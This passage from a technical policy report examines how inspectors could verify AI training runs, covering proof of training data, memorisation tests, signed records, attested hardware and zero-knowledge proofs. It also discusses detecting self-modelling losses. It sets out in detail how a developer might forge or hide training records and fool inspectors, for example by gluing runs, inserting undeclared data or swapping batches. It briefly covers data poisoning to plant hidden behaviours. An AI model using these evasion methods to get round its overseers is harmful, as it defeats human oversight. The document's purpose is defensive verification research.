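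This is harder than proof-of-learning, because a developer hiding a violation already has the true transcript and may be willing to pay for the training twice. Shavit left the problem unsolved but pointed out that the inspector has an advantage, because the developer must commit to a transcript before it knows which tests it will face. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

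*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) narrows the problem to the data and sets two conditions for what it calls proof of training data. The record must be faithful, meaning that training on the declared data produces the declared checkpoints. It must also be unique, meaning that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights through honest training, however long it searches. Without further rules, a developer could easily violate uniqueness by declaring that the finished model was the random starting point and that no training took place.

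Their tests are heuristics that catch known forgeries but are not proven to catch new ones. They also concede that any check that uses much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a record that is false about only a few examples, so they focused on larger deviations.

### A seed that depends on the data

To make the record unique, Choi and colleagues take the choice of random seed away from the developer. Before training, the developer hashes every example, joins the hashes and hashes the result:

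*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>a</sub>) ∘ *r*)

Here *H* is the hash function, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>a</sub> are the examples, and ∘ means joining end to end. The developer picks *r*, a 32-bit number, so it can train on the same data more than once with different seeds. Public random number generators then turn the seed *s* into the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer holds back the last examples in that order, and the inspector later uses them for comparison.

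Suppose a developer trains on a million documents and later wants to hide 50 of them. If it replaces even one, *s* changes completely, and so do the required starting weights and data order. The checkpoints it has already saved would no longer match the record, so it would have to train again to produce ones that do.

The seed also blocks two forgeries known from proof-of-learning. In one, the forger picks "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model. In the other, the forger designs or reorders examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. The second forgery requires knowing the current weights, but under this scheme the forger must fix the examples before knowing them.

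A forger could still try many values of *r* to find one that leads to the right model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for most neural networks. The hidden units can be in any order, so training has an enormous number of equivalent end points, and a random start would almost never lead to the one the forger needs. The argument fails for very simple models such as linear regression, where every start leads to nearly the same weights.

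Fine-tuning gets less protection because the starting weights come from the parent model, so the seed can fix only the order of the data. The inspector can test that order only if the developer saves at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data. The fine-tune of Heron-7B in the sample register entry has two checkpoints, which is just enough if it made a single pass.

### Measuring what a checkpoint remembers

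The inspector now knows which examples the model should have seen in each segment of the run. To find out whether it did, Choi and colleagues use the tendency of models to remember recent training data slightly too well. Their memorisation score for an example *d* at a checkpoint *W* is

*m*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on the held-back examples − loss on *d*

Both losses come from the same checkpoint. The jump after segment *i* is

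Δ(*d*, *i*) = *m*(*d*, *W*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *m*(*d*, *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

Suppose checkpoint 11 has an average loss of 3.00 on the held-back text and 2.98 on one document, so the document's score is 0.02. The developer then trains on a segment that includes the document. At checkpoint 12 the losses are 2.99 and 2.89, so the score rises to 0.10, a jump of 0.08. In the experiments, the average score for a segment peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it and then gradually declined.

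A single document is weak evidence, because some texts are easier to predict than others. The inspector therefore samples documents from the segment and counts how many have a jump above the median for all the training data. If the declared order is false, each document has an even chance of being above the median. The chance that 65 or more out of 100 would be above it is then less than 0.2 percent, so a count that high is good evidence for the declared order.

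The jumps also set a limit on how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. The inspector picks a small fraction *p*, say one tenth, and finds the level below which the lowest tenth of the held-back examples' jumps fall. Documents that the model trained on should rarely fall below that level, while skipped documents should do so as often as held-back ones. If the developer skipped a share *κ* of the segment, then

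share of declared documents below the level ≥ *κ* × share of held-back documents below the level

and therefore

*κ* ≤ share of declared documents below the level / share of held-back documents below the level

If 2 percent of the declared documents fall below the level, the developer skipped at most 20 percent of them (0.02 / 0.10). If only 0.5 percent do, it skipped at most 5 percent. A high limit gives the inspector a reason to repeat the segment, but it does not prove that the developer skipped data.

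### Choosing which segments to repeat

Choi and colleagues use these inexpensive tests on every segment and save replay for the suspicious ones:

1. Check that the record ends in the model under inspection.
2. Derive the seed from the data hashes. Reject the record if the starting weights do not match.
3. In each segment, take 1 percent of the examples at random, test the data order and calculate the limit on skipped data.
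4. Follow the loss on the held-back examples from checkpoint to checkpoint and look for sudden breaks.
5. Compare the distance the weights moved in each segment with the distances in neighbouring segments.
6. List every segment that fails a check, and add several at random.
7. Repeat the listed segments and compare the results with the logged checkpoints.

The random additions guard against a developer who adds data to every segment. All the weight movements would then be too large, and no segment would stand out.

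For each segment, the new memorisation tests need four sets of losses, each on 1 percent as many examples as the segment contains. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of a gradient, so the total is 4 × 0.01 × 1/3, or about 1.3 percent of the computation used in the original training. For Heron-7B's pretraining, that would be around 770 chip-hours, only slightly more than 59 randomly chosen replays would need. This would cover all 5,000 segments, but any replays would take additional chip-hours.

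### Which false records the tests exposed

The main experiments used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, in its version with 124 million weights. Choi and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models, the largest with 1 billion weights. They then simulated four kinds of dishonest developer:

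| False record | What the simulated developer did | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Glued runs | Switched to the checkpoints of another run after the ninth | A sudden jump in the weights; no memory of data from before the join |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Trained up to the fifth checkpoint, then calculated the rest as blends of that one and a final model | No memory of the declared segments, although the loss curve looked normal |
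| Skipped data | Left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment | The limit on skipped data, which replay could then confirm |
| Added data | Put undeclared text into one segment | An unusually large weight movement, and replay; the memorisation tests found nothing |

Gluing is the most relevant of these to a hidden sentience experiment. A developer could train a model on forbidden data early in a run, then report only the later part and attach it to the clean beginning of another run. The developer could hide the join by interpolating checkpoints between the two parts. Each invented checkpoint could also be trained briefly on the data it is supposed to have memorized, but this would change the weights further and might itself be noticeable.

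The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models. In the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, it was still visible near the end of training with a sample of only 0.1 percent. In the smallest model, which has 70 million weights, it was faint at that stage, and the limit on skipped data was too loose to be useful. On the largest model, the limit for honest training was still about 5 percent when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. A laboratory that kept one in 50 of Heron-7B's checkpoints would have this spacing, so an inspector might still be able to use the test years later. These experiments do not confirm that the effect is equally reliable in models with 7 billion weights or more, although the trend is encouraging.

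A developer who uses the declared data can still tamper with the updates. Su and colleagues tested proof of training data and two other existing methods against their targeted attack, which alters selected answers while staying within a verifier's limits. Each method failed in at least one setting. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that the developer followed the declared procedure just because the model remembers the declared documents.

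Replay has a weakness of its own if the inspector accepts the developer's program without reading it. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that ignores the examples and copies finished weights concealed in the data files. The inspector would repeat the segment and get the right answer. They suggest requiring the program to have separate parts for calculating the loss, the gradient and the update, so that weights can change only by

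new weights = old weights + *u*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *u* is a simple function of the gradients so far. The inspector can replace the developer's gradient calculation with a standard one and see whether the results agree.

### Swapping one batch for another

A forger who keeps the real checkpoints could try to falsify only the list of training data, replacing each forbidden batch with a permitted one that would have moved the weights in nearly the same way. Earlier researchers found such replacements by drawing many random batches from the permitted data and keeping the one with the closest result. If the difference is small enough, the forger can blame it on rounding.

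In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues repeated honest training steps on several types of network and compared the rounding errors with the errors left by the published forging methods. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. An inspector who sets the tolerance no higher than the errors in honest repeats should therefore catch these forgeries, but only in the steps the inspector repeats.

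A forgery with no error may still be possible. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues showed that infinitely many different batches can produce the same gradient. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding a batch made of legitimate examples, such as images whose pixel values stay between 0 and 255. They conjecture that this is computationally infeasible even for simple models, but nobody has proved it. The data-derived seed makes forgery harder still, because swapping a batch changes the required order of the whole dataset.

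### Data that nobody declared

The memorisation tests can only score documents that the inspector has. If the developer trained on all its declared documents and some undeclared ones, the declared documents pass, and the inspector has no copy of the others to test. The seed does not help detect them either, because the developer calculates it from the declared data alone.

In their GPT-2 experiments, Choi and colleagues took one segment of about 490 million tokens and enlarged it by 50 percent with web text or by 5 percent with computer code. The memorisation tests gave the same results as for an honest run. However, the weights moved further in that segment than in neighbouring ones, which showed where to look, and replay then revealed the addition. On the smallest Pythia model, replay also detected an addition of about 3 percent.

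Liu and Sharma (2026) also found in *Training Witnesses* that memorisation tests do not reliably detect added data, but that their own method of repeating a random 1 percent of updates does.

One way a developer can make added data less conspicuous is to drop an equal amount of declared data, so that the number of examples in the segment stays the same and the weight movement looks ordinary. The limit on skipped data may reveal this, since it could distinguish a segment missing 5 percent of its declared data from an honest one. A developer who replaces only 1 percent might pass both checks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments.

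A modest amount of added data could be enough to matter for a sentience rule. Suppose a developer adds 20 million tokens of dialogues that teach a model to report distress. If they are all in one segment of Heron-7B's pretraining, they make up 5 percent of it, the same share as the computer code in the GPT-2 test, and replaying that segment would probably expose them. If they are spread over five segments, they make up 1 percent of each and are less likely to produce a visible spike. An inspector who replays 59 of the 5,000 segments at random has about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of those five. The dialogues would be only a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining data, but small amounts can have large effects. According to a paper by Souly and colleagues that Liu and Sharma cite, an attacker needs about the same number of examples to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model,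 whatever the model's size.

An inspector who suspects a particular kind of hidden data could write similar text and use it as a probe. For example, if the scores for distress dialogues jump at checkpoint 3,200 but those for other dialogues do not, segment 3,200 should go on the list for replay. Choi and colleagues did not test this use of the score. The method would fail if the hidden data looked different from the probes, and a legitimate batch of novels or medical interviews might cause the same jump.

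The gap is much smaller for a short fine-tune, because the inspector can repeat the entire run. For long runs, the inspector has to choose which parts to check, partly on suspicion and partly at random, and the regulator has to decide how much undeclared data it will accept missing.

### Why reinforcement learning falls outside the scheme

The seed depends on hashing all the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, most of the data does not exist yet, because the model generates it during the run. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, other online training, or several models trained together. Shavit had faced the same problem when proposing that developers commit to their data in advance.

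The protocol allows for data that arrives in large instalments. The developer hashes each instalment as it arrives and uses the hash to derive a new seed and a new order. This works only if an instalment has too many possible orders for the developer to try them all. Eight examples have 40,320 orders, which a computer can try quickly, while 64 have more than 10⁸⁹. In reinforcement learning, a developer may also use a whole set of attempts in a single gradient step. Their order then doesn't affect the result, so fixing it provides no protection.

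Memorisation scores are also harder to interpret. The model wrote the attempts itself, so it usually assigned them a fairly high probability before training on them. Training may then make low-scoring attempts less likely, so a genuine record can contain negative jumps. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about identifying the questions a developer used. It recommends examining how the model's behaviour on a question has changed, since there is no fixed answer text to test.

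This exception is awkward for a rule about affect-like systems. An agent that loses reward as its simulated energy falls is trained by reinforcement learning, and so would be a language model rewarded for avoiding certain internal states. Shavit's list of properties that a training rule might cover includes the share of steps that use reinforcement learning. That share would be a natural trigger for a rule about affect-like systems, but his proposed commitment cannot yet verify it.

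Exempting reinforcement learning would not be practical either, because developers now rely on it for reasoning, mathematics and programming. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that the method works well only if the starting model already produces the desired behaviour with reasonable probability. A developer who wanted to strengthen a model's reports of distress might therefore fine-tune it on examples first, and that earlier run would have a fixed dataset that an inspector could check with the ordinary tests.

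### Checking the links one at a time

No published method appears to fully prove what data was used in reinforcement learning, but work from 2025 and 2026 offers ways to check parts of the process. A complete record would have to connect the questions, the attempts, the scores and the gradient steps.

The questions and the reward program are the easiest parts to verify because a developer usually has both before the run starts. It can hash them then and derive the order of the questions from the seed.

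The next step is to check that each attempt came from the checkpoint that supposedly generated it. Projects that spread reinforcement learning over strangers' computers already face this problem. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), contributors generated attempts for a central trainer, which typically rejected those from outdated checkpoints. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a more direct check. For every token, the contributor's software takes the 32 largest internal values, rounds them and condenses them into a four-byte sketch. A validator compares the sketches with those from the correct checkpoint, allowing for small differences between chips. A million tokens would need only 4 megabytes of sketches. These projects protect the trainer from dishonest contributors, but a sentience inspector would have to run the same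 check on the trainer.

An inspector who can run the reward program on the logged attempts can easily verify the scores. If the developer will not hand over a reward model, it can instead supply a cryptographic proof that a score came from a particular model. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system that produced these proofs in 50 to 206 seconds each for reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights. A run of 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight attempts at each question, has 256,000 scores. Proving them all in sequence on one machine would take at least 3,500 hours, while proving a random sample of 500 would take 7 to 29 hours. The proof does not cover the conversion of the text into the model's internal numbers. Liao and colleagues also make no claim about whether the reward model is a good one, so a model that rewards expressions of misery could pass the test.

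When the model acts in a simulated world, the inspector also needs to know that the world responded as logged. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) records every event and update in a hash chain, then replays the simulation from the same starting seed to check whether it produces the same events. The paper states that a successful replay does not prove that the declared training procedure produced the record.

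Even if every link passes, the developer could have chosen which attempts to keep. Suppose it declares eight attempts per question but generates 80 and logs only eight, chosen so that the ones expressing distress have the highest scores. The declared checkpoint generated every logged attempt and the declared reward program scored it, but the selection has changed what the model learns. The rule should require the developer to log discarded attempts too. Inspectors cannot forbid selection outright, because some standard methods discard questions that the model always or never answers correctly.

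A developer could still leave attempts out of that log, so the inspector should control the random numbers the model uses to generate text. Baker and colleagues suggest making a workload's outputs depend on a value the inspector supplies. If the developer must derive the seed for each attempt from that value, the question and the attempt's number, the inspector can regenerate attempts one to eight and see whether they match the log. They also think controlling the random variation between repeats adds little overhead when a model is only generating text, so this check is more realistic than repeating the training exactly. They, too, propose checking how a developer generated online data instead of fixing its order, but nobody has yet tested such a check against a developer trying to defeat it.

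Undeclared data is a problem here too, because a developer could insert an extra round of attempts, with a different reward, between two logged checkpoints. The questions, attempts and scores in the log would all be genuine, so the inspector would find the extra round only by repeating the gradient steps between those checkpoints.

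## Checking a run while weights and data stay confidential

An inspector needs the weights, the data and the training code to rerun a segment of training or test what data a checkpoint has memorized. Developers guard all three as trade secrets, and anyone who copies Heron-7B's 14-gigabyte weight file can use the model without paying to train it. If an inspector has a duty of confidentiality, a court can punish a leak but can't undo it.

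Several methods let the developer keep its files and give the inspector only the result of a check. They differ in what the inspector has to trust, the resources they require and how much information they reveal.

### Sealed computers and attested hardware

A sealed computer is a machine with no outside connection that both parties have examined and guard together. The developer loads the checkpoints and data, the inspector loads the checking program, and only an agreed result leaves the room. Replaying 59 segments of Heron-7B's pretraining would produce 59 pass-or-fail verdicts, so even a malicious checking program could leak only 59 bits through them, compared with the 112 billion bits in the weight file.

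The inspector can also ask new questions without new cryptography. For example, a program could search the data for dialogues about distress and print only the number it finds. But each party must trust that the other has not tampered with the machine, and a very large model would need a room full of sealed chips.

With attested hardware, the inspector trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of guarding the machine. The processor isolates the checking program and signs a hash of it along with the result, as in the Atlas pipeline. Verifying that signature from another location is called remote attestation. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, modern CPUs and some AI chips already support remote attestation.

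*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties such hardware can provide. Integrity means that nobody tampered with the computation, and confidentiality means that outsiders see only what the program releases. Neither guarantees that the input is true. In the paper's example, a trusted computer can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. It could likewise confirm which file a developer trained on, but not that the file's description was true.

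The chip manufacturer is a weak point when the inspector and the developer answer to different governments. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a handful of companies own these chips' designs, so an international agreement would depend on those companies' supply chains. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. The overhead of attestation in large training runs is also uncertain, since the Atlas tests covered only small models.

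### A signed record of every step

*Training Witnesses*, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, makes the training software produce its own evidence. They designed it to help readers trust machine-learning papers without repeating expensive experiments. The software works in this order:

1. Before training, it hashes the starting weights, the optimizer state and the compiled training program. It also measures the program's size, because a very large program could contain training data that the developer never declared.
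2. Before each step, it takes a sketch of the weights, which is a much smaller set of numbers calculated from them, and hashes the optimizer state and the batch of data.
3. After the step, it takes another sketch. This must match the sketch at the start of the next step, so an extra, unrecorded step between the two would break the record.
4. A random number calculated from the record decides whether to check the step. By then the developer has committed to the result, so it cannot cheat only on the steps that will escape a check.
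5. If the step is selected, the software restores the earlier state, repeats the step and compares the results.
6. It signs the record and adds it to a hash chain. Each signing key works once, and the software derives the next key from it, so someone who steals a key later cannot re-sign earlier entries.

The sketch has to be fast because the software calculates it at every step. The software multiplies each weight matrix *θ* by a fixed, narrow matrix *Q* and hashes the product *θQ*. If a row of *θ* has 1,000 weights and *Q* has ten columns, the row shrinks to ten numbers. Someone could still alter the row without changing those ten numbers, but Liu and Sharma prove that this requires altering at least 11 weights. During a check, the software also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, so it may catch such an alteration.

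The batch gets two hashes. One is an ordinary secure hash, and the other makes the text searchable. For every stretch of *L* tokens, the software records

fingerprint = (*d*<sub>1</sub> × *a*<sup>*L*−1</sup> + *d*<sub>2</sub> × *a*<sup>*L*−2</sup> + … + *d*<sub>*L*</sub>) mod *p*

where *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*L*</sub> are the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary, *a* is a fixed number and *p* is a large prime. An inspector with a copy of a document can calculate its fingerprints and look for them in the record. The inspector can also see what share of the text matches no declared file, without seeing the text itself. That would help to expose undeclared data. However, the search finds only exact matches, so rewording a passage defeats it. A rival who obtained the record could also use it to test guesses about the data.

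### Tests and weak points of Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. When it checked 1 percent of steps, it detected false, added and missing data almost every time if the amount was large enough to plant a hidden behaviour. At 2 billion weights, on two Nvidia H100 chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without the system. If the same slowdown applied to Heron-7B, pretraining would need about 11,000 extra chip-hours, but nobody has published a test at that size.

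In these experiments the false data was spread evenly through the run, which makes it easier to catch. If *k* steps are false and the software checks 1 percent of steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>

Each step of Heron-7B's pretraining uses about 4 million tokens. A developer might want to hide 20 million tokens of dialogues about distress. If the dialogues make up 1 percent of the data in 500 steps, the software has a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of those steps. If they fill five whole steps, the chance is only 5 percent. A regulator could require more frequent checks, and checking every step would be practical for a fine-tune that takes three chip-hours.

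The mathematical guarantee is also weak against a developer who designs changes to escape the sketch. In a model with 2 billion weights, checking one weight at random has about a 1 in 180 million chance of finding one of the 11 altered weights in the example. Experiments provide stronger evidence. Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-weight model's answers to chosen texts while keeping its other behaviour and its sketch the same. The sketch detected every altered model in their published results.

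The inspector also has to trust the module that signs the record. The module runs on the developer's own machine and protects its keys by obfuscation, meaning its code is deliberately hard to understand. A developer who extracts the keys or changes the module without being noticed can sign a false record. Liu and Sharma gave the package to an AI agent running Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. The agent failed after eight hours, but they did not commission a full security audit, and a developer with a valuable secret and a team of engineers could try for much longer. The module would be safer on an independently controlled or attested processor.

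*Training Witnesses* also gives weights only limited protection. Its scheme can hide the training method and the text, but the inspector needs the starting weights and optimizer state, and has to run the sketch on the final checkpoint. An inspector checking a fine-tune of Heron-7B would therefore receive Heron-7B, unless the check took place on a sealed computer. As with replay, the starting weights could come from an earlier forbidden run that the check would miss.

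The security proof treats an abandoned run as a failure, because a developer could otherwise restart until no check landed on a false step. A regulator would therefore need a rule for resuming runs that crash.

### Proving a step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use such a proof to show an inspector that one step of the declared training program, applied to committed weights and data, produced the next committed weights. The inspector would not see the weights or the data.

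Software makes such a proof by turning the calculation into a long list of equations and showing that the secret numbers satisfy all of them. This takes far more computation than the calculation itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen, which took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 500,000 steps in sequence would take 14 years, and Heron-7B has 700 times as many weights.

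Training is easier to prove when a run fine-tunes only a small add-on to the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which took about 250 seconds to prove each step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take about 70 hours on one chip, which would be feasible for an inspectorate investigating a suspicious case. However, VeriLoRA proves a version of the calculation in whole-number arithmetic, and its result can differ slightly from what the training chips computed.

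The June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is for large pretraining runs. It would prove the chips' actual arithmetic, including rounding, but only for the parts of the run that the inspector selects.

- **Before training**, the developer publishes one hash that covers the starting weights, the dataset and a detailed description of a training step. The description itself stays secret. The inspector then picks random examples, and the developer proves that it performed the first step on them correctly.
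- **During training**, the chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers per layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the data passing between machines. Without them, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.
- **When the inspector challenges a step**, the developer loads the saved weights and repeats the calculation on its own chips. It feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a checking program and proves that it ran correctly. The checking program compares the results with the earlier hashes and recalculates a random sample of the numbers.

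The sample normally contains 4,605 numbers from each result. If 1 percent of the numbers in a result are false, the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>4,605</sup>, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one number in 10,000 is false, the chance rises to 63 percent. The inspector can sample more numbers, but the work increases in proportion.

The developer could also commit to limits before training and prove at each challenge that it had respected them. Proposed limits include a cap on total computation, a ban on a type of training such as reinforcement learning, and a cap on the share of the data that a public classifier flags. For example, a regulator could use a classifier that recognises dialogues about distress to cap their share of the data without reading any of the text. But a developer who can run the classifier could rewrite the dialogues until it no longer flags them.

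### The disputed cost of zero-knowledge training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge methods would multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000. Heron-7B would then need 29 billion chip-hours, which would take a cluster of 10,000 chips more than three centuries. The new design adds an estimated 2 to 10 percent, or between 1,200 and 5,800 chip-hours if the same share applied to Heron-7B.

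Most of the saving comes from sampling the numbers in a step instead of checking them all, and from leaving most steps unchallenged. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that sampling reduces the proof for one step by a factor of about 82,000. A full-step proof for a model with 405 billion weights would still occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours and cost around $14,000. A mixture of small and large challenges over the whole run would add about $326,000 to a training budget of $100 million.

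Much of the estimate is untested. The largest part, the overhead of making chips repeat their arithmetic exactly, is based on measurements of a model with 7 billion weights, where it was 1.6 percent for short texts and 8.2 percent for longer ones. The overhead of hashing and proving is projected. The estimate also assumes one particular way of dividing a model among chips, and there is no efficient method yet for making results repeat exactly with a common alternative.

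The design is a blueprint for dense pretraining, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only some of the weights for each token, though many leading models use both. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and estimate that a deployable prototype would take about three years. The riskiest problem is producing a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's gradient calculation in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has done. If that proves impossible, the team would have to redesign the scheme.

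Hardware faults would complicate inspections too. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. A single fault looks exactly like tampering, so an inspector would need to know what pattern of faults to expect before accusing anyone.

The network taps would not detect a short fine-tune on a single server, because it sends no training traffic between machines. The inspector would have only the developer's own hashes and no independent evidence to check them against.

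### Proofs about the finished model

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove a test result instead. The inspector first chooses what to measure, such as the average loss on a text. The developer then commits to a checkpoint before the inspector reveals the text, so the developer cannot train the checkpoint to do well on that particular test. Finally, the developer proves the model's score on the text without showing the weights.

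Liang and colleagues estimated that generating a proof for a 512-token text would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. They calculated these times by adding up measurements of the main parts of the calculation on artificial numbers, so a complete proof may take longer.

A sentience inspector could use such proofs to test whether a hidden checkpoint has memorised particular dialogues. Suppose the inspector has 100 dialogues that the developer may have trained on and 100 similar ones that it could not have. Proving the loss on all 200 at two checkpoints would take 400 proofs, or about 11 hours at 100 seconds each. If the loss fell much more between checkpoints on the suspected dialogues than on the others, the inspector would have a reason to demand the training record. But the losses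 would not prove how the model acquired its behaviour, because two checkpoints with quite different histories could have the same losses.

FlashProve, from November 2026, instead proves that a particular committed model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to detect a provider that secretly substitutes another model, and suggests that similar proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

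FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second, and that checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Proofs take about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. An inspector who asked for proof of one reply in 1,000 would therefore add about 7 percent to the cost of serving the model. Anthropic does not promise that the running code matches the version whose security the team formally proved.

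These methods are improving quickly. According to figures in *Sable* (2026), FlashProve's proving time per token per active weight is about a fiftieth of that of zkLLM, a 2024 system, although FlashProve ran on a newer chip and proved a different statement. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs for commercial services that do not require the provider to change how it runs the model.

Replay does not connect the training record to the model in use, but inference proofs can. If the final checkpoint in the record matches the one committed in FlashProve, the inspector can connect the declared training to the replies users receive. If the model stays on a private server, the inspector has no replies to check.

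### Choosing a scheme

All these schemes certify only what the developer enters into them, and none rules out other runs. A developer could obtain a perfect *Training Witnesses* record for one fine-tune of Heron-7B and train another copy on a server without the software. Network taps might reveal a large second run if its traffic crossed a monitored cable, but not a job on one server. The inspector still needs chip counts, scheduler records and power meters to look for undeclared runs.

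For short fine-tunes, a sealed computer is probably the best choice today, because the inspector can use it to repeat the entire run in a few chip-hours and to answer questions about the data. Signed records are more useful for long runs, provided someone other than the developer controls the signing module. Zero-knowledge proofs of training justify their overhead mainly when the developer will not allow its files on any machine the inspector helped set up.

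| Scheme | Best use | What the inspector must trust | Cost | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed computer | Replaying short runs; searching the data | The joint examination and guarding of the machine | The replay itself, plus chips and guards | Only the agreed result |
| Attested hardware | Running an agreed check at the developer's site | The chip's manufacturer; the absence of physical tampering | Under 8 percent in small tests; uncertain for large runs | Only what the program releases |
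| *Training Witnesses* | Recording a long run as it happens | The protected module on the developer's machine | At most 19 percent more time and 11 percent more memory at 2 billion weights | Starting and final weights; searchable fingerprints of the data |
| Zero-knowledge design of June 2026 | Large dense pretraining runs, once someone builds it | The cryptography, the checking program and the network taps | An estimated 2 to 10 percent | Whether sampled steps and declared limits hold; the approximate size of the model |
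| zkLLMPoT | Testing a hidden checkpoint | The cryptography and its implementation | An estimated 41 to 131 seconds per 512-token text | The design of the network and its score, but not its training history |
| FlashProve | Linking a reply to a committed model | The cryptography and its implementation | About 72 to 94 times ordinary use, for each reply proved | Which committed model replied, but not how the developer trained it |

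## Looking in training records for work on affect-like or self-modelling capacities

An inspector can establish which program ran, and on what data, by replaying the run or checking its signed record. To find out whether the run was meant to produce an affect-like or self-modelling capacity, the inspector has to read and understand both the program and the data. Researchers have openly built or proposed systems with such capacities, and their designs are a good guide to what to look for.

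### A loss for predicting the network's own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained image and text classifiers to predict some of their own activations while learning their main task. They added one output to the last layer for each activation to be predicted, and minimised

*L* = *w*<sub>c</sub> × *L*<sub>c</sub> + (*w*<sub>s</sub> / *n*) × Σ(*â* − *a*)²

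Here *L*<sub>c</sub> is the ordinary classification loss, *a* stands for the *n* activations, and *â* stands for the predictions. The weights *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>s</sub> set the importance of each task. Suppose three activations are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the network predicts 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0, which average about 0.017. With *w*<sub>s</sub> at 10, self-prediction adds about 0.17 to the loss.

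The inspector would look in the code for a loss whose target is the network's own activations instead of a dataset label. The settings would include the layer to predict and the value of *w*<sub>s</sub>, which Premakumar and colleagues call the auxiliary weight. The shape of a checkpoint can also reveal the extra task. One of their digit classifiers had 512 hidden units and ten classes, so its last layer needed 522 outputs, 512 to predict the activations and ten for the classes. They removed the extra outputs before measuring the network's complexity. A developer could do the same before saving the final model, so the inspector should also examine an intermediate checkpoint.

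Such a loss has a good innocent explanation. Self-prediction regularises a network, pushing training towards simpler solutions. On all three tasks, the last layer's weights clustered more closely around zero, and an estimate of the network's effective number of parameters fell. Accuracy usually stayed the same or dropped slightly, though it rose a little on movie reviews.

The code can help test this explanation. A network can reduce the self-prediction loss by predicting better or by making its activations easier to predict, and the simplification presumably comes from the latter. If the code stops gradients from flowing through the target activations, the network has much less scope to make them easier to predict, and regularisation becomes a less convincing reason for the loss. The size of *w*<sub>s</sub> is a poor guide to intent, because the researchers used values from 0.5 to 500 depending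 on the task.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) trains a network to predict how changes to its internal structure would affect its behaviour. The training program therefore has to alter the network and record the consequences. Dropout, a standard regularisation method, also switches off units at random, but it does not train the network to predict the effect.

### A reward tied to an internal variable

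Living bodies keep variables such as temperature within limits, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed machines that regulate themselves in a similar way and would, they expected, "exhibit equivalents to feeling". Other researchers have put homeostasis into reinforcement learning. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the reward

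*r* = *β* × (*D*<sub>before</sub> − *D*<sub>after</sub>)

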